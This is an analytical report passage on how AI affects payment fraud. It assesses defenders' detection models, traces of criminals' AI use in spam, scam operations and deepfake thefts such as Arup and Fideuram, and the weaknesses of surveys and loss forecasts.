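The Pay.UK pilot has the clearest baseline. For three months, technology companies built machine-learning models on historic transfers from participating banks, then looked for fraud that the banks' own systems had missed. Financial IT's *Featurespace's Pilot with Pay.UK Again Demonstrates the Potential for National Payments Systems* (2024) reports that one participant, Featurespace, found 43% of the missed fraud, worth £138.7 million a year. The average across participants was 40%, or £112 million.

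At the pilot's ratio of five false alarms for each fraud, one alert in six is correct. To stop 1,000 more frauds, a bank would have to question or delay 5,000 genuine payments. That ratio is good by the standards of payment fraud, and the interruptions may be acceptable if the payments are large. But the pilot measured detection in old data. In live use, some customers would insist on paying after a warning, and fraudsters would change their methods.

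These qualifications can disappear when others report the result. Visa, another participant, said it had identified 54% of the fraud that got past the banks and could save Britain £330 million a year. PaymentsJournal later reported that a British pilot of Visa's product "has already prevented" up to $460 million in losses. The similar sums suggest that this is the same pilot. If so, the pilot prevented no losses, because the payments had been made long before.

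### The Treasury's billions

The US Treasury reports its gains in dollars, but AI accounts for only part of the total. Government Executive (2024) reported that the Treasury had prevented and recovered over $4 billion in fraudulent and improper payments in fiscal 2024, up from $652.7 million the year before. Improper payments include honest mistakes. According to CDO Magazine, $1 billion of the total came from using machine learning against check fraud. Most of the rest came from identifying high-risk transactions ($2.5 billion) and from wider risk-based screening.

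The check program had already recovered $375 million in fiscal 2023, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI Recovers $375M*. Its growth therefore explains about a fifth of the overall increase. Miskell's combined total for 2024 and 2025 implies that the program recovered about $0.9 billion in 2025, so the gain seems to have leveled off. The Treasury says check fraud had risen 385% nationwide since the pandemic, so it also had more fraud to find.

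For scale, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, estimates that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion to fraud each year. A billion dollars is less than half a percent of the lower figure.

### How fraud teams use generative models

Several payment companies now train models to predict the next payment, much as chatbots learn by predicting the next word. In The Stack's *Stripe's semantics of money AI turns heads*, Gautam Kedia of Stripe says that payments have structure and order, like language, but fewer distinct "words" and less grammar. Stripe did not know in advance whether the method would work.

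*TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes Visa's model, which reads each card's transactions in the order they happened. Some details stay fixed, such as the issuing bank, while others change with each payment, such as the merchant and the amount. After reading each payment, the model predicts the details of the next one and how the payment network will respond to the current one, for example by declining it.

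The model predicts a range of plausible amounts as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the prediction for a card's next purchase is about $30, with one standard deviation equal to a doubling. A $60 purchase is one standard deviation above the prediction, and a $480 purchase is four, which makes it very surprising. Predicting the merchant the same way would mean calculating a probability for each of more than 150 million possibilities, which would take too much memory. During training, the model therefore only has to pick out the real merchant from a random sample of others.

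Yeh and colleagues report that the model improved the detection of abnormal behavior by 111% over Visa's existing systems. Abnormal behavior is not always fraud, since a customer on vacation may also buy unusual things in unusual places. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) describes a model that combines payment histories with links between accounts, because a customer's history may look ordinary while their device is connected to known fraud. When the researchers adapted the trained model to a new business, it scored 34.5% higher on the business's chosen measure than the same design trained from scratch. This baseline is more informative than Visa's because it isolates the benefit of the earlier training, but the result does not show how much money the model saved.

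Such models have features of both generative and predictive AI. They are trained the way chatbots are and could in principle generate plausible shopping histories, but banks use them to score payments. They also depend more on private data than on publicly released language models, so neither fraudsters nor small banks can get the same advantage by downloading a model. *CADENCE* (2026) notes that Visa trained TREASURE on six billion card transactions, and that PRAGMA, a similar model for consumer banking, was trained on 24 billion events involving 26 million users.

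Banks also use generative AI to produce artificial fraud cases for training detection models. But if a bank has only a few real examples of a new scam, the artificial cases may repeat the peculiarities of those examples. To tell whether the artificial cases help, the bank has to test the model on real fraud that it kept out of the training data.

Language models can also summarize cases for investigators or rank alerts by severity. Visa's A2A Protect adds a plain-language explanation to each alert, but Visa gives no figure for the time this saves. Mastercard's *AI is helping banks save millions by transforming payment fraud prevention* (2026) describes a survey of 300 payment executives, 83% of whom said AI had greatly sped up investigations. These are opinions about AI in general, not just generative AI. Organizations that had used AI for over five years reported nearly twice the average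 savings, but the survey dates from 2025, so they must have started with older tools.

The most valuable use of AI against authorized fraud may be questioning customers. A bank could use a language model to ask why someone is sending £8,000 to a new account, detect that the answer resembles a scammer's script, and tailor its response. FedPayments Improvement suggests that call centers could consider what callers say along with their voiceprints, but cites no results. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, highlighting words helped people recognize fraudulent texts, but no payments were involved.

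Phone and messaging platforms could intervene even earlier, while the scammer is still talking to the victim. But counting blocked messages or removed accounts would not show how much money this saves, because a scammer can open another account and most scam messages would have failed anyway.

### Project Hertha

Criminals often move stolen money through accounts at several banks, each of which sees only its own part of the chain. *Project Hertha* tested whether the operator of a payment system, which sees all the transfers, could help. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, ran the project with the Bank of England.

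All the data were simulated. The researchers trained generative models on anonymized bank records to create 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions across eight fictional banks. They added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types, designed with advice from experts. About 1% of accounts were illicit. Each bank had all the data on its own customers, while the payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each transfer and coded identifiers for the two accounts.

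Each detector flagged the 1% of accounts it considered riskiest. The table gives the share of illicit accounts found.

| Type of scheme | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

Cooperation thus raised the number of illicit accounts found by 12%, or about 50 more in every 1,000. Because the number of flags stayed the same, each additional illicit account found meant one fewer honest customer flagged. Cooperation helped most in detecting complex schemes that used many accounts at different banks.

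An earlier BIS project, Aurora, found a threefold improvement in detection and 80% fewer false alarms. Aurora and Hertha differ in several ways, but much of the gap in their results probably comes from the baseline. Aurora compared its methods with isolated banks using fixed rules, while Hertha's isolated banks already had good machine learning. Companies that advertise large gains from AI may also be comparing it with old rules.

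A newer type of model, built on the same architecture as chatbots, helped most with unfamiliar schemes. For the payment system alone, its score on these rose 130%, from 0.10 to 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the result was still poor. On familiar schemes, the score rose only from 0.43 to 0.47.

The simulated data identify every illicit account, which no real bank's data do. But the detectors were tested on crimes that experts had imagined, and real criminals may behave differently or adapt. The data also left out business accounts. Hertha is good evidence that a view across banks adds information, but the 12% gain is less certain to hold in practice.

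### What holds defenders back

Detectors need confirmed cases to learn from. In Hertha, models that looked for anomalies without labeled examples found 6% of illicit accounts, while the payment system's trained model found 39%. Banks would therefore have to keep telling the payment system which flagged accounts turned out to be criminal. The project did not resolve how banks could do this lawfully, without exposing customers' data or tipping off suspects.

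Even government agencies struggle to share data with each other. The Treasury's Do Not Pay service lets agencies check payments against records of deaths, closed bank accounts and ineligible recipients. In fiscal 2024, only 4% of federal programs had completed the legal steps for full access, and approval to add a database could take a year or more. Miskell says the Treasury has since cut the approval time to a few months. Its staff tested 19 new data sets that could prevent about $28 billion in improper payments, many times what machine learning has saved on checks.

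Some of these checks don't need AI. KTVU's *Treasury intercepts nearly $99M in federal payments to deceased individuals* (2026) reports that the Treasury screened 885 million payments and flagged about 4,900 to people recorded as dead. Permission to check death records may help the Treasury more than a better model would.

Small banks have too few transactions to train large models and less money to buy them. Visa advertises that A2A Protect works from the first day, without months of learning from a bank's own payments, which should help small banks. Barr suggests that regulators work with "core providers", the companies that run many small banks' main computer systems, so that these banks get better defenses through software they already use.

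Fear of annoying honest customers also limits what a bank can do with a good detector. Barr observes that people with a large digital presence, who are the most exposed to deepfakes, may also be the ones who most want effortless payments. Stripe's business customers face a similar tradeoff when they sign up new sellers, because asking for more documents drives some honest sellers away while asking for fewer lets in more fraudsters.

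### Putting both sides' gains in the same units

Attackers' gains in the phishing trials were clicks and cents per click, while defenders report percentage improvements in detection. To compare them, both have to become money. If a bank stops a share r of attempted fraud and a new tool improves that share by a fraction g, losses stay the same when attempts grow by a factor of

(1 − r) / (1 − r(1 + g)).

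Comparing a defender's percentage improvement with an attacker's requires knowing what share of fraud the defender already stopped. With Mastercard's average improvement of 20%, a bank that stops 70% of attempted fraud would stop 84%, and attempts could grow by 88% before its losses rose. A bank that stops only 30% would stop 36%, and a 9% rise in attempts would cancel the gain.

A card network could supply most of the missing evidence by running its old and new models on the same month of payments, allowing each the same number of alerts, and publishing the value of the fraud each caught. Running the new model again without its generative components would show how much they contributed. To account for customers who ignore warnings, the network would also need a randomized trial of the kind described earlier.

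## Traces of AI in criminal messages, accounts and payments

Criminals' emails, accounts with AI companies and cryptocurrency payments contain some evidence of the tools they use. Investigations of individual thefts sometimes uncover more. This evidence comes from real fraud rather than laboratory trials, but it is much better for showing whether criminals use AI than for measuring how much extra money they make with it.

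### How much spam AI writes

Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda, an email security company, to estimate how much spam AI writes, using unsolicited and malicious emails sent between February 2022 and April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains that they trained detectors to recognize AI-written text and assumed that people had written all the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They counted any of those older emails that a detector flagged as a false alarm, which let them measure the false-alarm rate before looking for AI in later emails.

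*Over half of spam emails now generated by AI, new study finds* (Hipolito, 2025) reports a study's conclusion that AI was writing 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise messages. The formula used earlier for synthetic phone calls, (q − F) / (D − F), shows how much such estimates depend on the detector. The table applies it with invented error rates, assuming that 51% and 14% are the shares of emails the detector flagged.

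| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | True AI share of spam | True AI share of business email compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 53% | 14% |
| 5% | 95% | 51% | 10% |
| 10% | 95% | 48% | 5% |
| 5% | 70% | 71% | 14% |

False alarms hardly affect the spam estimate, but they could account for most of the apparent AI use in business email compromise. In the third row, people would have written about two-thirds of the flagged business email compromise messages.

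The older emails give a good measure of the false-alarm rate in 2022, but that rate may have risen since, for example if people who read a lot of AI-written text began to write like it. The detection rate is harder to measure. Researchers need emails they know AI wrote, so they usually have to generate them. Criminals may use other models or edit the results. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes scammers who told ChatGPT to remove em dashes, which many people take as a sign of AI.

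The share of emails that AI writes can also be much larger than the share of spammers who use it. Columbia University researchers found evidence that attackers use models to polish their emails and to produce several versions of the same message. If nine spammers each write and send one email, and a tenth spammer uses AI to write and send nine versions of another, AI has written half the emails although only one spammer in ten used it. If a criminal writes an email in clumsy English and has a model correct it, a detector may classify the whole email as AI-written.

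Even an exact figure for the share of spam written by AI would not show that spammers were making more money. Suppose they sent a million emails in 2022, all written by people, and a million in 2025, half written by AI. If both kinds worked equally well, as they roughly did in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, the number of victims would be the same. Spammers could already send one template to a million people for almost nothing, so AI saves them little work. According to Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, is not worried about AI-written spam as long as it remains text.

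The lower figure for business email compromise may matter more, because a single successful attack can be worth millions. To find out whether AI helps these attacks succeed, researchers would need to know how many emails written with and without AI got past the filters, and how many of each led to a payment.

### What OpenAI sees of scammers

AI developers can read what criminals ask their models to do if they can identify the criminals, but many requests are ambiguous. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or part of a crime. OpenAI's investigators therefore look for patterns in a user's behavior instead of judging each request alone. They also follow tips from other companies.

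OpenAI reports that all the scam operations it banned in the first nine months of 2025 used AI mainly to work faster or on a larger scale. Most of their requests were for simple tasks like translation. One group, probably in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write text messages inviting Americans to join investment groups on WhatsApp. Anyone who joined saw half a dozen "investors" discussing their trades, but the scammers had generated the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in one block. A scam center in Myanmar used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places to its workers.

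Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering, told reporters that the company had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to Scripps News. Efficiency gains alone can still help scammers. In Herley's theory, they can profit from pursuing more people when each conversation costs less, even if the scams themselves stay the same.

Criminals' use of ChatGPT seems to have broadened since. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. The agency used an automated chatbot as well as people who typed requests into ChatGPT. In July, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reported on a Cambodian network that also generated pictures of passports, legal notices and trading screens. The network may have contacted hundreds of targets. The scammers' messages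 mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these losses and does not know the total.

OpenAI's records also leave out criminals it has not caught and those who use other companies' models. One group it banned for phishing had asked ChatGPT how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. A rise in banned accounts could mean more crime, better detection or a shift from another model to ChatGPT.

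### Three scam checks for every scam

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than for scams. It did not explain how it reached this figure. The closest it came was in a company newsletter, *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, which attributes the estimate to Jack Stubbs, an OpenAI investigator, and puts scam checks at about 15 million messages a month.

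The estimate also varies between publications. The newsletter compares the number of people protecting themselves with attempts by scammers, while a summary of an OpenAI event compares interactions with attempts. Someone who asks five questions about one suspicious text is one person but could count as five interactions. Only the October report includes "up to", which makes three the upper limit.

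The true ratio of scam checks to scam requests may well be lower, because scam checks are easier to recognize. People who receive a suspicious message tend to ask openly whether it is a scam, whereas a scammer who wants a love letter translated has no reason to mention the fraud. Each scam request that OpenAI fails to recognize makes the ratio look more favorable to defenders.

More importantly, the ratio of defensive to criminal uses doesn't measure how much money each side saves or gains. Suppose ChatGPT receives 15 million scam checks and 5 million messages from scammers each month. If one check in 1,000 prevents a $500 loss, the checks save $7.5 million. If one scammer's message in 1,000 leads to an additional $3,000 loss, scammers gain $15 million. Defenders would then use ChatGPT three times as much as scammers but get half the benefit.

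Nobody knows the real values. Many people who ask ChatGPT about a message are already suspicious and would not have paid, while a scammer can send one AI-written text to thousands of people. But many scammers could have used an ordinary translation program instead. OpenAI says ChatGPT helped people recognize scams from every operation in its October report, but it does not say how often ChatGPT gave the wrong answer. OpenAI could learn more by asking a random sample of the users who asked about a message whether they had been about to pay and what they did afterwards.

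### Scam groups that buy AI tools

Public ledgers called *blockchains* record cryptocurrency payments under coded addresses instead of names. The company Chainalysis analyzes these ledgers to work out which addresses probably belong to scammers. Its 2026 crime report compared scam operations that had visible links to sellers of AI tools with operations that did not.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports that scam operations linked to AI vendors took $3.2 million each, while the others took $719,000. The linked operations also made 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* interprets this as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". But the figures compare different operations, and those that buy AI may already have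 been richer.

This could explain the whole gap. In the invented example below, large operations take $5 million each and small ones take $500,000, whether or not they use AI.

| Link to an AI vendor | Large operations | Small operations | Average takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 40% | $3.2m |
| No | 5% | 95% | $725,000 |

The averages almost match Chainalysis's, although AI doesn't increase anyone's takings. Large operations have more money for tools and more staff who could use them. They also make more payments, so analysts have more chances to notice one to an AI vendor.

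Another bias works in the opposite direction. A group that pays for a chatbot by credit card, or runs an open-weight model for free, would be counted as having no link to AI. If AI does increase takings, this error would make its effect look smaller.

Operations with a link made nine times as many transfers as those without, but took 4.5 times as much money. If the transfers were mostly payments from victims and the operations lasted equally long, the average payment was about half as large. That would fit the theory that scammers pursue less profitable victims when conversations cost less. But the average payment to crypto scams as a whole rose from $782 to $2,764 in 2025, according to ForkLog, so if AI was making payments smaller, something else had a much stronger effect.

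Chainalysis could better test the effect of AI by following each operation before and after its first payment to an AI vendor. For example, if takings doubled among operations that bought AI in March, and rose by half over the same period among similar operations that did not buy it until a year later, the difference would be a rough estimate of the effect. The estimate could still be too high, because groups may buy new tools when they are about to expand anyway.

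The often-quoted total of $17 billion for crypto scams in 2025 is partly a forecast. *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing* (Garcia, 2026) reports it as money stolen, but Chainalysis had identified about $14 billion by January 2026 and expected to find more. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $9.9 billion and later raised it to $12 billion. Growth in 2025 was therefore about 41% based on the two early counts, or 42% based on the forecast and the revised 2024 figure. Comparing the forecast with the original 2024 count would give a misleading 72%.

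Losses to impersonation scams reportedly rose by 1,400%, but impersonation does not require AI. For example, one scheme Garcia describes is a text message about an unpaid road toll.

### What happened at Arup

Individual cases can show what AI contributed to a theft if the facts are established. In the Arup case, the size of the loss and the use of deepfakes are well established. Police said in February 2024 that everyone on the video call except the victim was fake (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported a loss of HK$200 million, or $25.6 million, in 15 transfers. Arup confirmed in a statement to CNN, published by KEYT, that the criminals had used "fake voices and images".

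But the employee probably never talked with the deepfakes. In the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, the security secretary said police believed the criminals had recorded the meeting in advance, using public video and audio of the chief financial officer. They ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message.

If the police are right, the fraud needed much less advanced technology than a live deepfake. It would also have been easier to stop, because a recording cannot respond to an unexpected question like the one that stopped the attempted fraud at Ferrari.

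### What happened at Fideuram

The theft from Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, is less well documented. It took place in February 2026, and the newspaper Corriere della Sera first reported it in September. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment.

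According to these accounts, Fideuram's chairman received an urgent WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for help with a foreign transaction. A man who sounded like a senior lawyer then phoned to confirm it. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) adds that the chairman knew the lawyer personally, and that emails apparently from the law firm supplied the account details. The chairman had his finance department send €95 million abroad, mostly to China and Hong Kong. The sum was not unusual for a bank that manages €450 billion.

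| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| €95 million left the bank | Unnamed sources and Corriere della Sera's reconstruction |
| €36 million is still missing | The same |
| A judge froze €13 million in Portugal | il Giornale, which names the judge and dates the order to May |
| Criminals cloned the lawyer's voice with AI | Unnamed sources and the reconstruction, with no forensic analysis cited |
| Prosecutors have identified one suspect | Press reports of an investigation, with no conviction |

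The third row comes from il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026). AI use is among the least certain parts of the story, since a good human impressionist could also have made the call. If the voice was a clone, it may well have been decisive. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiment often accepted clones of strangers' voices, but here the victim apparently accepted a clone of someone he knew.

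The reports also disagree about how much money was recovered. Reuters reports €53 million recovered and €36 million missing, which leaves €6 million unaccounted for. Il Giornale reports €59 million recovered, which accounts for the difference. It also says Fideuram had "over 40" million blocked in China. Together with the €13 million in Portugal, that is at least €53 million, so Reuters may have rounded down the same recoveries.

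After the deception had succeeded, the bank quickly noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted other banks and authorities in several countries. It got most of the money back or had it frozen, but the rest passed through a network of accounts and into cryptocurrency. A yearly total could include this case as a loss of €95 million or €36 million, depending on whether losses are measured before or after recovery.

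### How a few thefts can dominate a total

Hong Kong police began keeping separate figures on deepfake fraud in 2023 and had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024. In the first, a gang used face-swapping software to apply for loans worth HK$200,000. The second was the Arup theft of HK$200 million, and the third was a fake video call that cost a trading company nearly HK$4 million. The Arup case accounts for about 98% of the money involved.

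The legislator who asked for these police figures had cited a study that found deepfake scams in Hong Kong rose tenfold in a year. Both the study and the police figures could be correct if the study counted failed attempts.

Later figures are just as unstable. The largest fraud in Hong Kong in the first nine months of 2025 was a HK$145 million theft in which scammers used a deepfake to pose as the victim's acquaintance, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*. Police recorded no deepfake scams from January to May 2026, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026). A single theft could have produced another very large total, so the lack of recorded cases doesn't show that the threat had disappeared.

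Suppose thefts of this size occur at random, on average once every two years. About 61% of years would have none, 30% would have one, and 9% would have two or more. Annual losses could therefore go from nothing to hundreds of millions and back even if the underlying risk stayed the same.

Large thefts have less effect on broader totals. The Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong* puts all fraud losses in the city at about HK$9.2 billion in 2024, so the Arup theft made up only about 2%. It could still have noticeably affected the growth in losses over a few months. Lo's *Hong Kong police reveal small rise in number of online scams* reports that losses to online scams rose by 37% to HK$2.2 billion in the first five months of 2024, while the number of cases rose by less than 1%. If that total includes Arup, losses would have risen by about 25% without it.

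How police classify a large theft can matter even more. The Arup fraud began with a phishing email, but according to Hong Kong government figures, all phishing losses in 2024 came to HK$53.5 million, about a quarter of what Arup lost. The police must have counted the theft under another heading. If they had counted it as phishing, losses in that category would have risen sharply that year instead of falling by almost half.

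Such categories would be much easier to interpret if they were published with the number of cases, the median loss, and the total loss with and without the largest case.

A list of known cases is also incomplete. The Fideuram theft stayed out of the news for seven months, and Milan prosecutors are investigating two more suspected voice-cloning frauds against Italian banks, according to il Giornale. One involved about €24 million and the other about €2 million, and investigators have not linked them to Fideuram or to each other. Banks have little reason to publicize such thefts, and failed attempts are even less likely to come out. The known cases therefore cannot show how often voice cloning works.

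## Surveys, expert workshops and forecasts

Fraud investigators see many cases that never reach the news, so their impressions could fill some gaps in public records. Surveys and workshops collect these impressions, and consulting firms use similar judgments to forecast losses. People often quote the results as if they were measurements of fraud.

### What fraud examiners report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) and SAS, a company that sells anti-fraud software, survey ACFE members. For the *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026), they sent 30 questions to 77,392 members in October 2025 and received 713 usable responses, a response rate of 0.9%. Of the respondents, 54% fight fraud inside a single organization, 25% work for a government, regulator or police force, and 20% work for firms that other organizations hire.

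Most respondents thought AI-powered fraud had grown over the previous two years. For deepfake social engineering, in which a fake voice or face helps to manipulate someone, 44% reported a significant increase and 33% a slight one. According to Retail Banker International, 75% reported an increase, significant or slight, in consumer scams, 75% in AI-forged documents and 72% in deepfakes fed directly into identity checks.

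These percentages are shares of respondents, so they don't measure the size of the increase. An examiner who saw two deepfakes instead of one and another who saw 2,000 instead of 1,000 could give the same answer. ACFE also asked about the volume of fraud rather than losses, so someone whose employer faced more attempts and stopped them all could truthfully report an increase.

The low response rate also matters because a difference of one percentage point between two groups' response rates could turn an even split into a large majority. Suppose only half of ACFE's members had seen deepfake fraud rise, and 1.42% of them answered, compared with 0.42% of the others. The overall response rate would still be 0.9%, and 77% of the answers would report a rise.

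The most quoted result is that only 7% of respondents consider their organizations more than moderately prepared for AI-powered fraud, meaning they chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale. The other 93% include those who chose the middle point, "moderately prepared", so not all of them felt unprepared. The question also measures confidence rather than defenses. Staff at a well-protected bank may feel less secure because they know more about what gets past them.

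Answers about what an organization uses are more reliable, because an examiner is likely to know whether colleagues have a tool. Only 16% said their organizations used generative AI against fraud, while 58% planned to and 26% did not expect to. Of those whose organizations used it, 49% said it was applied to detecting phishing and scams, which is about 8% of all the organizations. Two years earlier, 83% had expected to adopt it within two years, according to SAS's *8 in 10 fraud fighters expect to deploy generative AI by 2025* (2024). Different people may have answered the two surveys, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

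Defenders have adopted generative AI much more slowly than they expected. More than 16% of payments may still benefit from it, since a few large banks and card networks handle much of the money.

### A survey of banks

Feedzai, which sells fraud detection to banks, published a survey in *More than 50% of Fraud Driven by AI and Hyper-Realistic Impersonations* (2025). An independent research firm questioned 562 fraud and financial crime professionals at financial institutions in March and April 2025. Of these, 92% said criminals used generative AI, and 60% called voice cloning a major concern.

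A bank that had seen one cloned voice all year could count towards the 92%, so nearly every bank could report that criminals used AI even if it played a part in only one fraud in 1,000. Feedzai's headline claim, that AI is involved in more than half of all fraud, is much stronger, and the announcement gives no calculation to support it. Only 2.2% of complaints to the FBI mention AI. That count misses many cases, but a survey about whether criminals use AI can't establish that the true share exceeds half.

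Feedzai also reports that 90% of institutions use AI against fraud. Its figure covers only financial institutions and includes predictive models, so it isn't directly comparable with ACFE's 16%. Even for machine learning in fraud analysis, ACFE's figure was just 25%, up from 18% in 2024.

### Nine scam experts in Singapore

A workshop can explore the reasons behind such answers. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes five workshops that a team mostly from Google held between March 2024 and January 2025. The 43 participants worked in trust and safety, the field concerned with harmful content and behavior online. Separate groups met for six hours each at a Google office to discuss child safety, elections, harassment, violent extremism and scams.

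The scam group, nine people in Singapore, expected generative AI to attract new criminals as well as help existing ones. One participant imagined people who had never committed fraud seeing how easy it had become and deciding to try. Participants also described how a scammer could use one platform to generate messages in ten languages, build matching websites and make phone calls directing people to those sites. In a romance scam, one person could supervise a dashboard of chatbots instead of writing to a few victims by hand.

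The group thought investigation was the most promising use of generative AI for defenders. It could help investigators trace the accounts, communications and payments behind a scam and anticipate how criminals would use the technology. Participants hoped that pressure from AI scams would push banks, telephone companies, online platforms and police to share more data. ACFE's surveys have shown no such effect so far. The share of organizations contributing to data-sharing groups fell from 35% in 2024 to 28% in 2026, and those that stayed out most often cited privacy.

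Participants in all five fields expected attacks to outpace defenses at first and stronger defenses to follow. The scam experts were less worried about a lasting shift than some of the others. Child-safety teams rely heavily on lists of known abusive images, which don't work against an endless supply of new ones. Scam defenders already use AI against well-organized opponents, and they expected both sides to gain speed and scale, which would preserve what Kelley and colleagues call "the current uneasy balance".

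The same group also expected many more scammers and victims. The two expectations are compatible because, as in the missile example, losses can rise sharply when both sides do more, even if neither gains an advantage.

The prediction of stronger defenses deserves less weight than the prediction of stronger attacks. In the last exercise, Kelley and colleagues asked participants to write an optimistic story, set two years ahead, about generative AI reducing harm in their field. They acknowledge that the design may have influenced what people said, but believe that open discussion offset this. Participants also knew that Google, which sells generative AI, was running the study.

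Nine people in one city cannot establish how common a tactic is, and Kelley and colleagues warn against treating the findings as representative. The workshops are useful for identifying mechanisms that others can measure. For example, if one scammer can now supervise dozens of chatbots, investigators should find many more simultaneous conversations in seized accounts than before.

### How one answer can add billions

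Surveys of the public can estimate losses, including those that victims never report. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Florêncio and Herley explain why these estimates are so unreliable. Losses are rare, and a few victims account for most of the money. Researchers usually cannot check the answers, and errors do not cancel out, because respondents can overstate a loss by any amount but cannot report a loss below zero.

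For example, suppose researchers survey 1,000 adults in a country of 200 million, so each respondent stands for 200,000 people. Nineteen say they lost $500 each to fraud. The table shows how the estimate of total losses depends on a twentieth victim.

| Twentieth victim's answer | Total in the survey | National estimate | Average loss per victim | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $10,000 | $2.0bn | $500 | $500 |
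| $5,000 | $14,500 | $2.9bn | $725 | $500 |
| $50,000 | $59,500 | $11.9bn | $2,975 | $500 |

When each survey respondent represents 200,000 people, a fraud victim who lost $5,000 but types an extra zero raises the estimate of total losses by $9 billion, while one who forgets a $500 loss lowers it by only $0.1 billion. A larger survey does not necessarily solve this problem. In a 2006 survey of nearly 5,000 people for the Federal Trade Commission, the researchers discarded two answers that would have added $37.3 billion to the total, roughly tripling it.

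Florêncio and Herley recommend comparing the average loss with the median, the loss of the victim in the middle. When the average is several times the median, a few people determine the result. They would discard any estimate published without the median or another measure of how concentrated the losses are. They also note that if victims are five times as likely as others to answer a survey about a rare crime, the estimated share of victims will be about five times too high.

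The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a nonprofit, publishes some of the most widely quoted estimates of scam losses, with support from Feedzai. GASA's *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024) put worldwide losses at $1.03 trillion, and its *Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025) put them at $442 billion. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that scammers took less, because GASA had stopped extrapolating from the countries it surveyed to the whole world and had begun removing at least the top 2% of reported amounts, or up to 5% in some countries.

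Removing the largest answers makes the estimate more stable but can also remove real losses. Some people lose their life savings to investment scams, and a survey that drops their answers will miss much of the harm. GASA's *Measuring What Matters* (2026) announced another new method, so we cannot tell from GASA's published totals whether losses rose as generative AI spread.

GASA's American estimate is based on a survey of 2,500 adults, of whom 558 said they had lost money, an average of $1,086.70 each. Scaled up to 267 million adults, that makes 59.6 million victims and $64.8 billion in losses. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), based on more than 5,100 adults, has a similar total but only about 15 million victims. That implies an average loss of about $4,500, four times GASA's. The surveys cover different periods and may define scams differently,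 but their similar totals do not confirm each other when the number of victims and the average loss differ this much.

Another approach is to multiply reported losses by a factor for underreporting. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates total losses at about seven times the FBI's figure, and puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Multiplying the FBI's $893 million in AI-tagged losses by the same factor gives almost exactly that amount. If the organization calculated it this way, the larger number adds no new evidence about AI, and it is accurate only if victims of AI fraud underreport to the same degree as other fraud victims.

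### Deloitte's $40 billion

In the best-known forecast, the consulting firm Deloitte predicted in 2024 that generative AI could enable American fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The 2023 figure covers all 26 types of crime that the FBI tracked, whether or not criminals used AI. Auto Finance News nevertheless described both figures as "losses tied to gen AI", which would mean that AI was responsible for practically all the fraud losses reported to the FBI in 2023.

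Deloitte scored each type of fraud for its exposure to generative AI, then assigned growth rates under conservative, base and aggressive assumptions about how widely criminals would adopt the technology. It based the rates on past trends and the judgment of its own specialists. Biometric Update reports that the conservative scenario produced a forecast of about $22 billion, so the assumptions about adoption can change the forecast by $18 billion.

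At the published growth rate of 32% a year, $12.3 billion would grow to $37.3 billion in four years, slightly short of $40 billion. Reaching $40 billion would take growth of about 34% a year. The table compares the 32% path with the losses the FBI has recorded, with the 2023 and 2024 figures taken from Equipment Finance News.

| Year | Path at 32% a year | Losses reported to the FBI |
|---|---|---|
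| 2023 | $12.3bn | $12.5bn |
| 2024 | $16.2bn | $16.6bn |
| 2025 | $21.4bn | $20.9bn |
| 2026 | $28.3bn | Not yet published |
| 2027 | $37.3bn | Not yet published |

As a forecast of total reported losses, this has been fairly accurate so far. But growth slowed to 26% in 2025, and losses would have to rise by about 38% a year in 2026 and 2027 to reach $40 billion. At 26% a year, they would reach about $33 billion.

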